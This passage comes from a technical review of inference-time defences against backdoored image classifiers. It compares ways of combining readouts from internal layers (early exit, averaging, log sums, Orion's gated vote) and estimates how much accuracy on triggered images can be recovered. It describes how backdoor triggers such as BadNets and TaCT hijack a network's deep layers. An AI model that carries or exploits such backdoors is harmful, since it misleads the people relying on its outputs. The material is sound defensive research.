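
Comparisons with neighbours are also less reliable when the reference set is small. When Le and colleagues cut the number of clean CIFAR-10 images per class from 20 to two, TED's average detection score fell from 0.87 to 0.69, while TED++'s fell only from 0.99 to 0.95. These scores again measure detection, and Huang and colleagues didn't report how label recovery changes with the size of the reference set. Label recovery seems likely to need more data than detection, especially on tasks with many classes.

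### What the readouts cost

The table gives the cost of adding internal classifiers, with parameters in millions.

| Network and task | Source | Parameters before and after | Training time per pass | Added time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Huang and colleagues | 15.3, 15.5 | 3.5 s | 1.7 ms |
| ResNet-56, Tiny ImageNet | Huang and colleagues | 0.9, 1.5 | 4.2 s | 0.8 ms |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | Kaya and colleagues | 21.2, 26.8 | 1.4 min | not reported |
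| ResNet-56, Tiny ImageNet | Kaya and colleagues | 0.9, 1.6 | 0.5 min | not reported |
| Wide ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | Kaya and colleagues | 7.4, 10.3 | 1.2 min | not reported |
| MobileNet, Tiny ImageNet | Kaya and colleagues | 3.4, 11.2 | 0.8 min | not reported |

Training for 25 passes takes about a minute and a half in Huang and colleagues' setting and 12 to 35 minutes in Kaya and colleagues'. At least part of the difference is because Kaya and colleagues used the full training set. The extra computation per image is negligible in both settings.

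Readouts can take up a lot of memory when there are many classes, because each class adds a row of weights to every readout. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, adding internal classifiers more than tripled the size of MobileNet, a network designed to be small.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Scores from different layers aren't directly comparable. If one layer's features are ten times as large as another's, its squared distances are a hundred times as large, and that layer would dominate a sum of nearest-centroid scores. Trained readouts produce probabilities, but one readout may be overconfident and another underconfident.

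The usual remedy is calibration. A readout is calibrated in the common sense if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Temperature scaling aims for this by dividing a layer's scores by a constant $T_\ell$ before the softmax:

$$p^\ell(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(s^\ell(x)/T_\ell\right).$$

The defender picks the $T_\ell$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on clean images left out of the readout's training. A value above 1 makes the readout less confident, but no value changes which class gets the highest score.

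A readout can be perfectly calibrated but useless, for example if it always gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 10%. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) also shows that this kind of calibration constrains only the probability of the top class. Suppose a readout gives "dog" 70% for a picture of a cat. Calibration doesn't determine whether "cat" gets 15% or one in a million. The logarithms of these are about −1.9 and −13.8, so if the defender adds up log probabilities, one layer that gives "cat" one in a million can outweigh several that recognised it. Neighbour votes have an extreme version of this problem, because a class with no votes has probability zero. Adding a small constant to every count avoids these zeros.

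The more serious difficulty is that the defender can calibrate only on clean images. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) uses held-out data to estimate how accurate each layer is at a given confidence, and warns that both this method and temperature scaling work poorly when new inputs differ from the held-out ones. Triggered images differ from the clean images used for calibration. The deep readouts tend to be the most accurate on clean images, so calibration makes their confidence appear reliable, but the trigger affects these readouts most.

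## How should the layers' scores be combined?

Each readout produces a set of class probabilities for an image, and the defender must combine them into one prediction. Most methods for doing this use the same formula and differ only in their layer weights. To keep the trigger from determining the prediction through the last layers, the defender can limit how much any one layer can affect it, or add a gate, which is a test used to decide whether to reweight the layers for each image.

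### One formula, several methods

Number the readouts from 1 to $L$, where readout $L$ is the model's own output. Let $p_c^\ell(x)$ be the probability that readout $\ell$ gives to class $c$, and let $w_\ell(x)$ be that layer's weight, which is zero or more. The combined score of class $c$ is

$$S_c(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell(x)\,\log p_c^\ell(x),$$

and the answer is the class with the highest score. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling all of them doubles every score. Adding weighted logarithms amounts to raising each probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (2023) calls this a product of experts. Wołczyk, Wójcik and colleagues (2021), in *Zero Time Waste*, call it a weighted geometric mean, and they add a factor for each class.

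| Method | Layer weights |
|---|---|
| Normal output | 1 on the last readout, 0 on the others |
| Early exit | 1 on the first readout that is confident enough, 0 on the others |
| Fixed depth weights | The same weights for every image |
| Gated reweighting | The normal output's weights, unless the image looks suspicious |

The early-exit rule of Kaya and colleagues stops at the first readout whose highest probability exceeds a threshold $q$. If none does, it uses the answer of the most confident readout. They used a small set of unlabelled images to choose a $q$ that met a computing budget, and set it to 0.8 for their backdoored network.

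The formula also covers temperature scaling. With temperature $T_\ell$, the logarithm of a layer's probability is

$$\log p_c^\ell(x) = \frac{s_c^\ell(x)}{T_\ell} - \text{a term that is the same for every class}.$$

The second term can't change which class has the highest combined score, so adding log probabilities gives the same answer as adding the class scores themselves. A temperature of 2 has the same effect as halving the layer's weight. A defender who calibrates each layer on clean images is therefore also choosing the layer weights, perhaps unintentionally.

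### A triggered cat

Suppose a network has four internal classifiers and a backdoor whose target class is "dog". For a cat picture that contains the trigger, the five readouts give these probabilities, invented for illustration. The remaining probability goes to a third class.

| Readout | Cat | Dog | log(cat/dog) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 1.84 |
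| 4 | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.32 |
| 5 (output) | 0.01 | 0.98 | −4.58 |

The normal output is "dog". Early exit with a threshold of 0.8 stops at the third readout and answers "cat". It only narrowly avoids the wrong answer, because with a threshold of 0.85 no readout before the output would qualify and the answer would be "dog".

Averaging the probabilities also gives "cat", by 0.486 to 0.432. Adding the logarithms with equal weights gives "dog". The last column shows why: the first four readouts favour "cat" by a total of 3.29, but the output alone favours "dog" by 4.58. If the other weights stay at 1, "cat" wins only when the output's weight is below

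$$\frac{3.29}{4.58} \approx 0.72.$$

This cut-off depends on how confident the backdoored output is. If the output gave "dog" 99.99% and "cat" 0.001%, its weight would have to be below about 0.29.

### Adding logarithms or averaging probabilities

A single near-zero probability can dominate a sum of logarithms, as the calibration example showed. *Ensembles of Vision Transformers as a New Paradigm for Automated Classification* (2022) describes this effect as a veto.

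Averaging limits each readout's influence. In the example, the differences between the two probabilities in the first four readouts add up to 1.24 in favour of "cat", and the output can favour "dog" by at most 1. With equal weights, "cat" therefore wins no matter how confident the output is. But averaging fails once the trigger controls enough readouts. If the fourth readout also gave "cat" 0.01 and "dog" 0.98, "dog" would win, because the last two readouts would favour it by 1.94 and the first three would favour "cat" by only 1.39.

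Wołczyk and colleagues preferred logarithms because they let the other readouts veto a confident but wrong one by giving its class a low probability. They compared the two rules on ordinary images with a ResNet-56. Logarithms did better throughout, but the difference was negligible on CIFAR-10 and clear only on Tiny ImageNet, which has many more classes. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) found something similar when combining separate models for different kinds of input. For every group of two to eight models, averaging the raw class scores worked best, followed by averaging calibrated probabilities and then uncalibrated ones.

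The veto works against the defender here because it comes from the backdoored output, which gives "cat" only 1%. The first three readouts all give "dog" at least 13%, and a shallow readout trained on a few hundred images is unlikely to assign a probability low enough to rule out the target class. So the evidence from ordinary images, which favours logarithms, doesn't carry over to triggered ones.

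In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) worked out theoretically when each rule is correct for two sources and a yes/no question. Averaging is correct when each source describes a different possible situation and only one of those situations is real. Their example is a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the English city or the American one. Adding the log odds is correct when the two sources have independent evidence about the same situation and both start from even odds.

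Each layer of a network computes its features from those of the layer before, so the layers' readouts are not independent and repeat much of the same evidence. Averaging suits the backdoor problem better in one respect, because the defender doesn't know whether the trigger controls the last layers.

Tammet and colleagues also prove that the two rules always pick the same answer when combining two equally weighted sources on a yes/no question. A defender who tested the rules on only two readouts and two classes would see no difference in accuracy.

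A third option is to ignore extreme readouts altogether. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, point out that an attacker facing an average of class scores can put all their effort into a single member of the group, whose high score then dominates. Their rule, CrossMax, works in three steps:

1. For each readout, subtract its highest class score from all its scores.
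2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any readout now gives it.
3. Score each class by its median over the readouts, or by its third-highest score when the readouts are layers of one network.

In the example, the median probability is 0.50 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog", so the median alone picks "cat", and the two subtractions don't change that. However, the researchers designed CrossMax against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker alters slightly at test time to fool an ordinary model. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the defence was less robust than they had reported, because it disrupted standard attacks but didn't stop stronger ones. That result doesn't establish how well CrossMax would work against backdoors.

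### Orion's outlier score and vote

Orion, the defence by Huang and colleagues, first checks whether an image is suspicious and, if it is, tries to correct its label. The check uses an outlier score with three parts. Here $p^\ell$ is the full list of probabilities from readout $\ell$, and $\hat{y}_\ell$ is its most probable class.

Consistency measures how far the internal classifiers are from the output:

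$$\Phi_c(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \lVert p^\ell - p^L \rVert_1.$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. Despite the name, a high value means the readouts are inconsistent.

Stability measures how much the predictions change between neighbouring readouts:

$$\Phi_s(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \bigl(1 - \cos(p^\ell, p^{\ell+1})\bigr).$$

Determinacy adds up the confidence of the internal classifiers that disagree with the output:

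$$\Phi_d(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \max_c p_c^\ell \cdot \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_\ell \neq \hat{y}_L].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The outlier score is

$$\Phi(x) = \alpha\,\Phi_c(x) + \beta\,\Phi_s(x) + \gamma\,\Phi_d(x),$$

with $\alpha:\beta:\gamma = 1:2:6$. A threshold that lets 95% of the clean reference images pass then separates suspicious images from the rest.

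Consistency alone can't distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary mistake. Kaya and colleagues had used the same sum, which they called confusion, to predict errors on ordinary images. On Tiny ImageNet, the normalised score averaged −0.29 when their VGG-16 was right and 0.71 when it was wrong. Huang and colleagues added the other two parts because images that are merely hard to classify can also produce disagreement in the shallow layers.

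For a suspicious image, Orion takes a vote:

$$R(x) = \arg\max_{j} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_\ell = j \text{ and } \hat{y}_L \neq j].$$

Each internal classifier votes for its most probable class, but votes for the model's output class don't count. If several classes tie, the one with the highest confidence wins. This method doesn't fit the general formula because it counts labels and mostly ignores probabilities.

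In the example, three internal classifiers choose "cat" and one chooses "dog". The "dog" vote doesn't count because "dog" is the model's output, so the answer is "cat". Leaving out the output's class helps when the trigger makes most of the internal classifiers choose that class too. Even if only the first one still chose "cat" and the rest chose "dog", the answer would be "cat".

### The same rules on a hard dog

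Now take an ordinary picture of a dog, with no trigger, that looks a little like a cat to the shallow layers:

| Readout | Cat | Dog | log(dog/cat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 | −0.61 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.03 |
| 5 (output) | 0.04 | 0.95 | 3.17 |

Real images can also mislead early readouts. Wołczyk and colleagues show photographs of birds that their system classified as aeroplanes because of the blue sky, sharp edges and grey silhouettes, before later readouts could correct the error.

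The first four readouts favour "cat" by a total of only 0.13, so the sum of logarithms gives "dog" as long as the output's weight is above about 0.04. Orion's vote without its gate gives "cat", since three internal classifiers choose "cat" and the "dog" vote doesn't count. The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Triggered cat | Hard dog |
|---|---|---|
| Normal output | dog | dog |
| Sum of logarithms, equal weights | dog | dog |
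| Sum of logarithms, output's weight 0.5 | cat | dog |
| Average of probabilities, equal weights | cat | dog |
| Early exit at 0.8 | cat | dog |
| Median probability | cat | cat |
| Orion's vote without its gate | cat | cat |

The last readout is very confident on both images but correct only on the hard dog. Rules that ignore it classify the cat correctly but misclassify the dog. Fixed weights can classify both correctly if the last readout's weight is between 0.04 and 0.72, but a more confident backdoor would narrow that range.

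Early exit classifies the dog correctly because none of the misled readouts is confident. An exit rule based on agreement, such as the one in *Early Exiting with Ensemble Internal Classifiers* (2021), would do worse. It stops once enough readouts have chosen the same class. With a threshold of three, it would stop at the third readout and output "cat" for both images.

### What a gate adds

Orion's vote needs a gate more than the other rules do, because without one, a single internal classifier that disagrees with the output is enough to overturn it, even if all the others agree with it. On Tiny ImageNet, a hard task, the VGG-16 that Kaya and colleagues trained was right for 59% of images, but its first internal classifier was right for only 24%. For at least 35% of images, then, the output was right and the first internal classifier disagreed, so an ungated vote would replace a correct label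 with a wrong one. The vote could correct at most the 16% of images for which the output was wrong and some internal classifier was right, so clean accuracy would fall to 40% at best.

With the gate, Orion changes the answer only for images whose outlier score is above the threshold. The score is about 18.7 for the triggered cat and 14.0 for the hard dog. Most of the difference comes from determinacy, because the internal classifiers that chose "cat" were more confident on the real cat. A threshold between the two scores would give the right answer for both images. But the threshold depends on the clean reference set. If the hard dog scores higher than 95% of those images, the gate flags it and the vote changes its label to "cat".

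At a threshold that passes 95% of ordinary images, relabelling can lower clean accuracy by at most about five percentage points. The actual loss should be smaller, since the model already gets many of the flagged images wrong. This assumes that new images resemble the reference images. The assumption can fail when the reference set is tiny, as in the traffic-sign results, where far more than 5% of ordinary images were flagged.

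If triggers are rare, most flagged images are still false alarms. Suppose one image in 1,000 has a trigger, and the gate flags 98% of triggered images and 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 images, it flags 98 triggered and 4,995 ordinary ones, so about 98% of the flagged images are false alarms.

Relabelling can be worthwhile even then if a missed trigger does much more harm than an ordinary mistake. Tammet and colleagues use the standard rule that a precaution is worth taking if the chance of harm exceeds the loss the precaution causes divided by the loss it prevents. If a missed trigger is 100 times as harmful as mislabelling an ordinary image, relabelling is worthwhile as long as it recovers a little over half of the flagged triggered images, even if it mislabels every flagged ordinary image.

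A gate doesn't have to be all or nothing. If $g$ is the estimated chance that a trigger controls the last two readouts, the defender could score each class by

$$g \cdot (\text{average of readouts 1 to 3}) + (1-g) \cdot (\text{output}).$$

This applies the averaging rule to two possible situations, "triggered" and "not triggered". The prediction for the triggered cat changes to "cat" once $g$ exceeds about 0.68, while the prediction for the hard dog stays "dog" until $g$ reaches about 0.85. Estimating $g$ is hard because an outlier score isn't a probability, and the defender has no triggered images to use in converting it into one.

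### Choosing weights without triggered images

The obvious way to choose the weights is to fit them to data. Wołczyk and colleagues did this by minimising the cross-entropy on ordinary training images, with the original network frozen. (They say a large weight means less confidence in a readout, but in their formula it gives the readout more influence.) Their method raised a VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 70.4% to 73.6%, although part of the gain may have come from links they added between neighbouring readouts. So using the earlier layers can improve clean accuracy.

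The same procedure could fail against a backdoor. The output is usually among the most accurate readouts on clean images, so fitting the weights on those images favors a large weight for the output. In the two examples, the output weight must be above 0.04 to get the dog right and below 0.72 to recover the cat, but clean images provide only the lower limit.

Tammet and colleagues show that if an overconfident source exaggerates the logarithm of its odds by a factor of $k$, its correct weight is $1/k$. As with calibration, though, we can't use clean images to estimate the last layer's $k$ on triggered images.

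Some of the settings in published methods also rely on attacked images. For example, *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025), a study of adversarial examples, measured how well each layer of a ResNet-20 classified clean and attacked images, and found that a weighted combination of layers 2, 3 and 4 did best on the attacked ones. A defender who has never seen the attack can't choose layers that way.

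Orion's ratio of 1:2:6 has a milder form of this problem. Huang and colleagues first scaled the three parts to have the same average on ordinary images, which needs only clean data. Then they gave stability half as much weight as the other two, because the parts differ in how well they separate triggered images from ordinary ones. They report that the resulting values were similar across datasets and attacks, so a defender may be able to copy them.

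Without triggered images, a defender could instead limit the loss of clean accuracy to, say, one percentage point, lowering the last layers' weights step by step until accuracy on held-out clean images has dropped by that much. This reduces the trigger's influence as far as the limit allows, but it doesn't guarantee correct predictions on any triggered images. The stopping point is also imprecise, because one percentage point of 500 images is only five images.

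Simple rules such as voting and averaging have fewer settings to get wrong. *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech* (2018) notes that voting has no parameters to tune, while averaging takes account of a class's support even when that class comes second. With either rule, the defender doesn't have to guess how confident the backdoored output will be. But the number and position of the readouts still affect how much influence each part of the network has. Adding two readouts near the end gives the last layers more influence in an average, even if every readout has the same weight.

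### When to give deeper layers more weight

Giving more weight to deeper layers helps as long as their extra accuracy comes from the object in the picture. This is usually true on ordinary images, and on triggered images it can be true until the layer where the trigger starts to determine the prediction. In the first example, three readouts recognise the cat, with readout 1 the weakest and readout 3 the best, so the ideal weights for that image would increase up to readout 3 and then drop to zero.

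With weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the shallowest readout to the deepest, the sum of logarithms classifies the hard dog correctly, but it favours "dog" for the triggered cat by 15.7, compared with 1.3 under equal weights. Weights of 1, 2, 3, 0 and 0, which ignore the last two layers, recover the cat but misclassify the dog. Cutting off the last layers therefore works best behind a gate that keeps most ordinary images from reaching the cut-off rule.

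The defender also has to know at which layer to cut. Ahlers and colleagues, who correct the hidden features instead of combining readouts, found that the best place to intervene was early in the network for BadNets and Blended but later for the input-aware attack. These depths may not match the best ones for reading out labels, but the finding makes it less likely that one set of depth weights suits every attack.

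Early exit and Orion's vote handle this better because they choose the layers separately for each image. Early exit works if some readout confidently predicts the true class before any confidently predicts the target class. Orion's vote works if the true class is the most common label among the readouts that disagree with the output. Neither requires the defender to know the depth at which the trigger starts to determine the prediction, but both need at least one accurate readout before that point.

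## How much accuracy on triggered inputs comes back?

On CIFAR-10, early exit and Orion's vote each restored the true label for about 80% of triggered images when the trigger was simple. Under TaCT, an attack that works on only one source class, Orion's vote restored the true label for about 20%. Each method's figures come from a single paper, and neither paper measured recovery on a harder dataset.

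### Depth weights lack a direct test

As of late 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that weights each layer's class scores by depth in a frozen backdoored classifier and counts how many triggered images get their true label. Whether deeper or shallower layers should count more is an open question. The closest evidence is the accuracy of individual readouts in Kaya and colleagues' backdoored network, which fell on triggered images from 87% at the fourth internal classifier to 12% at the output. Weights that favoured the last layers would probably have done badly there, but this evidence covers only one network and one trigger.

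*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* also weights layers, but for adversarial examples rather than backdoors. It leaves out the last few layers and gives each selected middle layer one vote, with the deepest selected layer breaking ties. The weights are simple by design, so the paper doesn't compare deep with shallow weighting.

*TED-LaST* gives more weight to layers where ordinary images of different classes form well-separated clusters. It uses these weights to detect triggered images, but they might be a poor choice for predicting the images' correct labels, because classes usually separate best in the deep layers, where the trigger also tends to have the most influence.

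The defence in *EarlyExodus* (Douch, Abid and colleagues, 2025) adds early exits to a network and trains them so that, on a poisoned input, the early exit gives the attacker's label and the final exit gives the correct one. Across seven attacks, this reduced the average attack success rate to about 3% and lowered clean accuracy by less than two percentage points. The result isn't direct evidence for reweighting, because the training changes the network itself and so doesn't show what a defender could read from a frozen model. The late layers are also the trustworthy ones here, which is the reverse of the pattern that reweighting relies on.

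The 2026 defences that freeze the model, Ahlers and colleagues' method and Yu's *InstantForget*, edit its hidden features and use its own final classifier for the prediction. That leaves early exit and Orion as the methods with recovery figures for a frozen model's layer-by-layer predictions.

### Early exit on one network

Kaya and colleagues tried early exit on their backdoored VGG-16, which labels any CIFAR-10 picture containing a white square as "dog". With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the share of triggered images labelled correctly rose from 12% to 84%, and the share labelled "dog" fell from 98% to 17%.

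As with this network's earlier figures, the 84% and the 17% overlap because about 10% of the test images were real dogs. If early exit classified all of those correctly, only about 7 of the 17 percentage points came from images that the trigger could have made the network misclassify as dogs.

The published figures also limit how far this can be off. Let $d$ be the percentage of all test images that are real dogs and got the label "dog". Among the other images, $84-d$ were right and $17-d$ were wrongly labelled "dog". Those two groups can't exceed the 90% of images that aren't dogs:

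$$(84 - d) + (17 - d) \leq 90, \quad \text{so} \quad d \geq 5.5.$$

Since $d$ is also at most 10, the corrected rates lie in fairly narrow ranges:

| | No defence | Early exit at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all test images | 12% | 84% |
| Labelled "dog", all test images | 98% | 17% |
| Recovery accuracy without the dogs | about 2% | 82–87% |
| Attack success rate without the dogs | about 98% | 8–13% |

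$d$ is probably close to 10, because the trigger pushes images towards "dog" and so is unlikely to make the model mislabel a real dog. In that case, recovery accuracy was about 82%, attack success was about 8%, and the remaining 10% of images were classified as neither "dog" nor their true class. The backdoor may not have caused all of the 8%, since ordinary classifiers also mistake some cats for dogs.

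Early exit's recovery accuracy of 82% is good compared with the network's clean accuracy of 92%. It is slightly worse than always answering from the fourth internal classifier, which was right for at least 86% of the non-dog images. But a defender who has never seen the trigger wouldn't know to pick that classifier, and early exit doesn't require them to. Early exit can misclassify an image in two ways: a shallow classifier may be confidently wrong, or no classifier may reach the threshold before the trigger controls the prediction.

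Kaya and colleagues report the backdoored network's clean accuracy only without early exits, so the effect of early exit on ordinary images is unclear. Early exit has no gate and applies to every input, so a low threshold could cause the network to misclassify thousands of ordinary images while correcting only a few triggered ones.

Their results for an ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 give some idea of how much accuracy is lost when images leave the network early. They varied the threshold to limit the average computation per image. With the network frozen, accuracy was 92.8% with the limit at half the usual computation and 84.0% at a quarter, compared with 93.1% for the full network. So a threshold of 0.8 might reduce accuracy negligibly or by several percentage points, depending on how early it lets images leave, which they don't report for the backdoored network.

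### Orion's vote on six attacks

Four years before Orion, early exit had arguably restored correct labels on one network without changing the input or the model. Huang and colleagues describe Orion as the first method to do this, to their knowledge. Orion adds a test on six attacks, using readouts trained on 500 clean images instead of the full training set of 50,000.

| Attack | Triggered images not given the target class before the defence | True label restored by the vote |
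|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.1% | about 80% (average of these three) |
| Blended | 14.1% | as above |
| WaNet | 2.6% | as above |
| Input-aware | 0.6% | more than half |
| Feature-hidden | 0.3% | more than half |
| TaCT | 5.6% | about 20% |

The middle column gives an upper limit on the share of triggered images the model could have labelled correctly without any defence. This limit is low for most attacks, so nearly all of the recovered accuracy comes from the defence. Under Blended, the model might already have labelled up to 14% of the images correctly.

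The models' clean accuracy under the first three attacks was about 91%, so a recovery accuracy of 80% is about 88% of their accuracy on ordinary images. The same ratio for early exit is about 89%. Both experiments used a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and Orion's BadNets trigger was also a white square in the bottom right corner. A small clean reference set may be enough for such a simple trigger, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure, including the size of the square and how the final answer was chosen.

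Huang and colleagues found similar recovery rates for all the original classes when they tested BadNets. They checked this because an average of 80% could hide classes for which the vote hardly works.

Against TaCT, however, Orion labelled only 20% of triggered images correctly. A vote that never returned the target class and otherwise guessed at random would be right for about 11%. The gate worked as well as it did against the other attacks, catching 97.0% of triggered images, so the readouts clearly differed from the output. But they mostly agreed on another wrong class, or on no class. The defence would look excellent by attack success rate, because nearly every triggered image avoids the target class, but most still get a wrong label.

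Huang and colleagues attribute the greater variation in the shallow predictions to more complicated class boundaries. This is plausible, since the network has to learn that the same trigger changes the label of one class and leaves others alone. But it doesn't fit easily with their description of the readouts' accuracy on ordinary images under TaCT as similar to that under the other attacks, with the features of clean images already learned in the shallow layers. If that description is right, the problem may affect mainly the source class or mainly images with the trigger.

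The 20% figure covers only images of aeroplanes, because TaCT was set up to turn aeroplanes into cars in this test. Aeroplanes aren't hard to recover in general, since rates under BadNets were similar across classes, but repeating the test with cats or trucks as the source would show whether 20% is typical of TaCT.

### What a gated vote gains and costs overall

Recovery accuracy doesn't measure the gate's effect on ordinary images. Huang and colleagues don't report clean accuracy after relabelling, but it can be roughly estimated from their other figures.

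Start with the gain. Under BadNets, the gate catches 97.8% of triggered images. If the vote is right for 80% of those, about 78% of all triggered images end up with their true label. About 20% get a third class, and the 2% that pass the gate mostly get the attacker's. (The paper doesn't say whether the 80% refers to all triggered images or only to the flagged ones. If it refers to all of them, the result lies between 78% and 80%.)

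The loss of accuracy comes from ordinary images that the gate flags by mistake. The vote ignores the class that the model chose, so if the model was right, relabelling always makes the answer wrong. In the worst case, the model had classified every flagged ordinary image correctly.

Let $p$ be the share of inputs with a trigger, $f$ the share of ordinary images that the gate flags, $g$ the share of triggered images it flags, and $r$ the share of those that the vote labels correctly. The defence then corrects $p\,g\,r$ of all inputs and spoils at most $(1-p)f$. These are equal when

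$$p = \frac{f}{f + g\,r} = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.978 \times 0.8} \approx 6\%.$$

If the gate flags 5% of ordinary images and all errors count equally, the errors Orion corrects outweigh those it introduces once roughly 6% of inputs contain a trigger. This estimate combines the detection rate for one attack with a recovery rate averaged over three attacks.

The gate flagged a different share of ordinary images for each model. Huang and colleagues tested it on 500 ordinary and 500 triggered images, so the number of false alarms can be calculated from their precision and detection figures. Under BadNets, for example, the gate caught 489 triggered images with 99.5% precision, which implies two or three false alarms, or about 0.5% of the ordinary images. The table repeats the estimate for all six attacks, using 80% recovery for the first three and 50% for the two where the vote restored a majority.

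| Attack | Ordinary images flagged in the test | Break-even share of triggered inputs | Break-even if 5% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.5% | 0.6% | 6% |
| Blended | 1.1% | 1.4% | 6% |
| WaNet | 0.2% | 0.3% | 6% |
| Input-aware | 2.0% | at most 4% | at most 9% |
| Feature-hidden | 6.6% | at most 12% | at most 9% |
| TaCT | 0.2% | 1% | 20% |

The smallest of these shares are based on a single image out of 500, so they are very imprecise. Most are also far below 5%, which is odd because the threshold should reject 5% of ordinary images. A cautious defender would use the figures in the last column for planning.

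Even 6% is a high share of triggered inputs for most real systems. A car is unlikely to encounter the attacker's sticker on one road sign in sixteen. But errors are rarely equally harmful. If giving a triggered image the attacker's label does ten times as much harm as mislabelling an ordinary image, and a correct label prevents all of that harm, the break-even point falls from 6% to about 0.6%.

The worst-case assumption also makes the estimate too pessimistic, because the model already gets some of the flagged images wrong. Yu directly measured the loss in clean accuracy from a different gate, which flags images whose features in the last hidden layer are unusual. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 9.5% of ordinary images, and applying the correction to them lowered clean accuracy from 95.4% to 89.2%, about two thirds of a percentage point for each percent flagged. If Orion's false alarms lowered accuracy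 at the same rate, its break-even point would be about 4% instead of 6%.

Yu's correction replaces the features of every flagged image with one fixed average of ordinary images outside the target class. The final classifier therefore gives all flagged images the same answer, which can be right for only one of the nine non-target classes, or about 11% of flagged triggered images. Yu doesn't report recovery accuracy, but the formula makes a higher figure unlikely. The correction looks better than early exit only on attack success rate, which fell from 99.5% to 7.1% averaged over four attacks.

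The gate also limits how much accuracy can be recovered. With the same settings on a VGG-16, Yu's gate flagged only 10.1% of triggered images, so even a perfect vote after it could correct only about a tenth of them. On the same type of network, Orion's gate flagged at least 97% under every attack on CIFAR-10 and at least 83.6% on traffic signs. Orion may do so much better on this network because it compares predictions from several depths, but the two teams trained their models separately and used partly different attacks.

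### Why harder tasks should recover less

Early exit and voting both depend on accurate readouts before the trigger takes over, and these are scarcer on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

Kaya and colleagues' early-exit tests on frozen networks without backdoors show how quickly this gets worse. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary images when early exit was limited to half the usual computation on average, followed by the full network's accuracy.

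| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 92.8% of 93.1% | 68.9% of 70.9% | 44.2% of 58.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 84.5% of 91.9% | 61.2% of 68.8% | 37.6% of 53.9% |
| Wide ResNet | 90.3% of 94.1% | 66.5% of 75.1% | 42.5% of 60.3% |
| MobileNet | 91.1% of 90.8% | 65.9% of 64.9% | 55.5% of 59.3% |

(Each cell is written as "accuracy with early exit, of accuracy without it".) On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 loses almost no accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet it loses a quarter of its accuracy, and two of the other networks lose about 30%. MobileNet loses much less, so the loss depends on the architecture as well as the task.

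These figures aren't strict limits for a backdoored network, since some images still pass through the late layers. The accuracy of individual internal classifiers gives a more direct ceiling. Suppose a trigger takes over after the fourth classifier, as it roughly did in the backdoored VGG-16. On Tiny ImageNet, that classifier reached about 90% of the full network's accuracy in VGG-16 and MobileNet, which means it classified about 53% of images correctly. In the Wide ResNet, accuracy didn't reach about 80% of the full network's until the fifth classifier, so the ceiling would presumably be below 48% of images.

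Choosing perfectly among the first four readouts would raise the VGG-16 figure only to 59%. The trigger may also disturb the shallow features, which would lower that limit further.

A real defender would also have weaker readouts. Kaya and colleagues trained theirs on all 100,000 Tiny ImageNet training images, while Huang and colleagues used 1% of that, or about five images per class. Huang and colleagues' backdoored ResNet-56 models had a clean accuracy of 45% to 47%, and they published no recovery figures for these models. If the early readouts kept 70% of the model's accuracy, as early exit did for ResNet-56 in the table, the vote might restore about a third of the labels. That estimate is probably too high, because the readouts would be trained on only about five images per class.

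The gate was also less reliable on Tiny ImageNet. Under WaNet, it flagged 75.4% of triggered images and, by the same calculation as before, about 9.8% of ordinary ones. With correct labels restored for a third of the flagged triggered images, about 25% of all triggered images would be classified correctly. If the model was right on 45% of the ordinary images flagged by mistake, its average rate, about 15% of inputs would have to be triggered before the defence corrected more predictions than it spoiled.

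A correction that uses much more information about the backdoor also recovers less accuracy on harder tasks. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* used a known trigger to measure how it shifted the model's features, then subtracted that shift from the features of triggered images without changing the weights. The model then gave the true label to 70.6% of triggered images on CIFAR-10, 39.5% on CIFAR-100 and 51.9% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with clean accuracy of 95.4%, 78.6% and 70.7%. The researchers didn't tune the method for recovery. The mix of attacks also differed between datasets, which may be why recovery was higher on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, even though Tiny ImageNet has twice as many classes.

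They also removed the trigger's direction from the weights, which a defender with a frozen model can't do. This cut attack success on Tiny ImageNet to 1.3%, but recovery accuracy was still only 56.4%. They attribute at least part of the shortfall to the trigger distorting the image, and no choice of layer weights can restore details that the trigger has covered.

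## Does reweighting carry over to transformers and language models?

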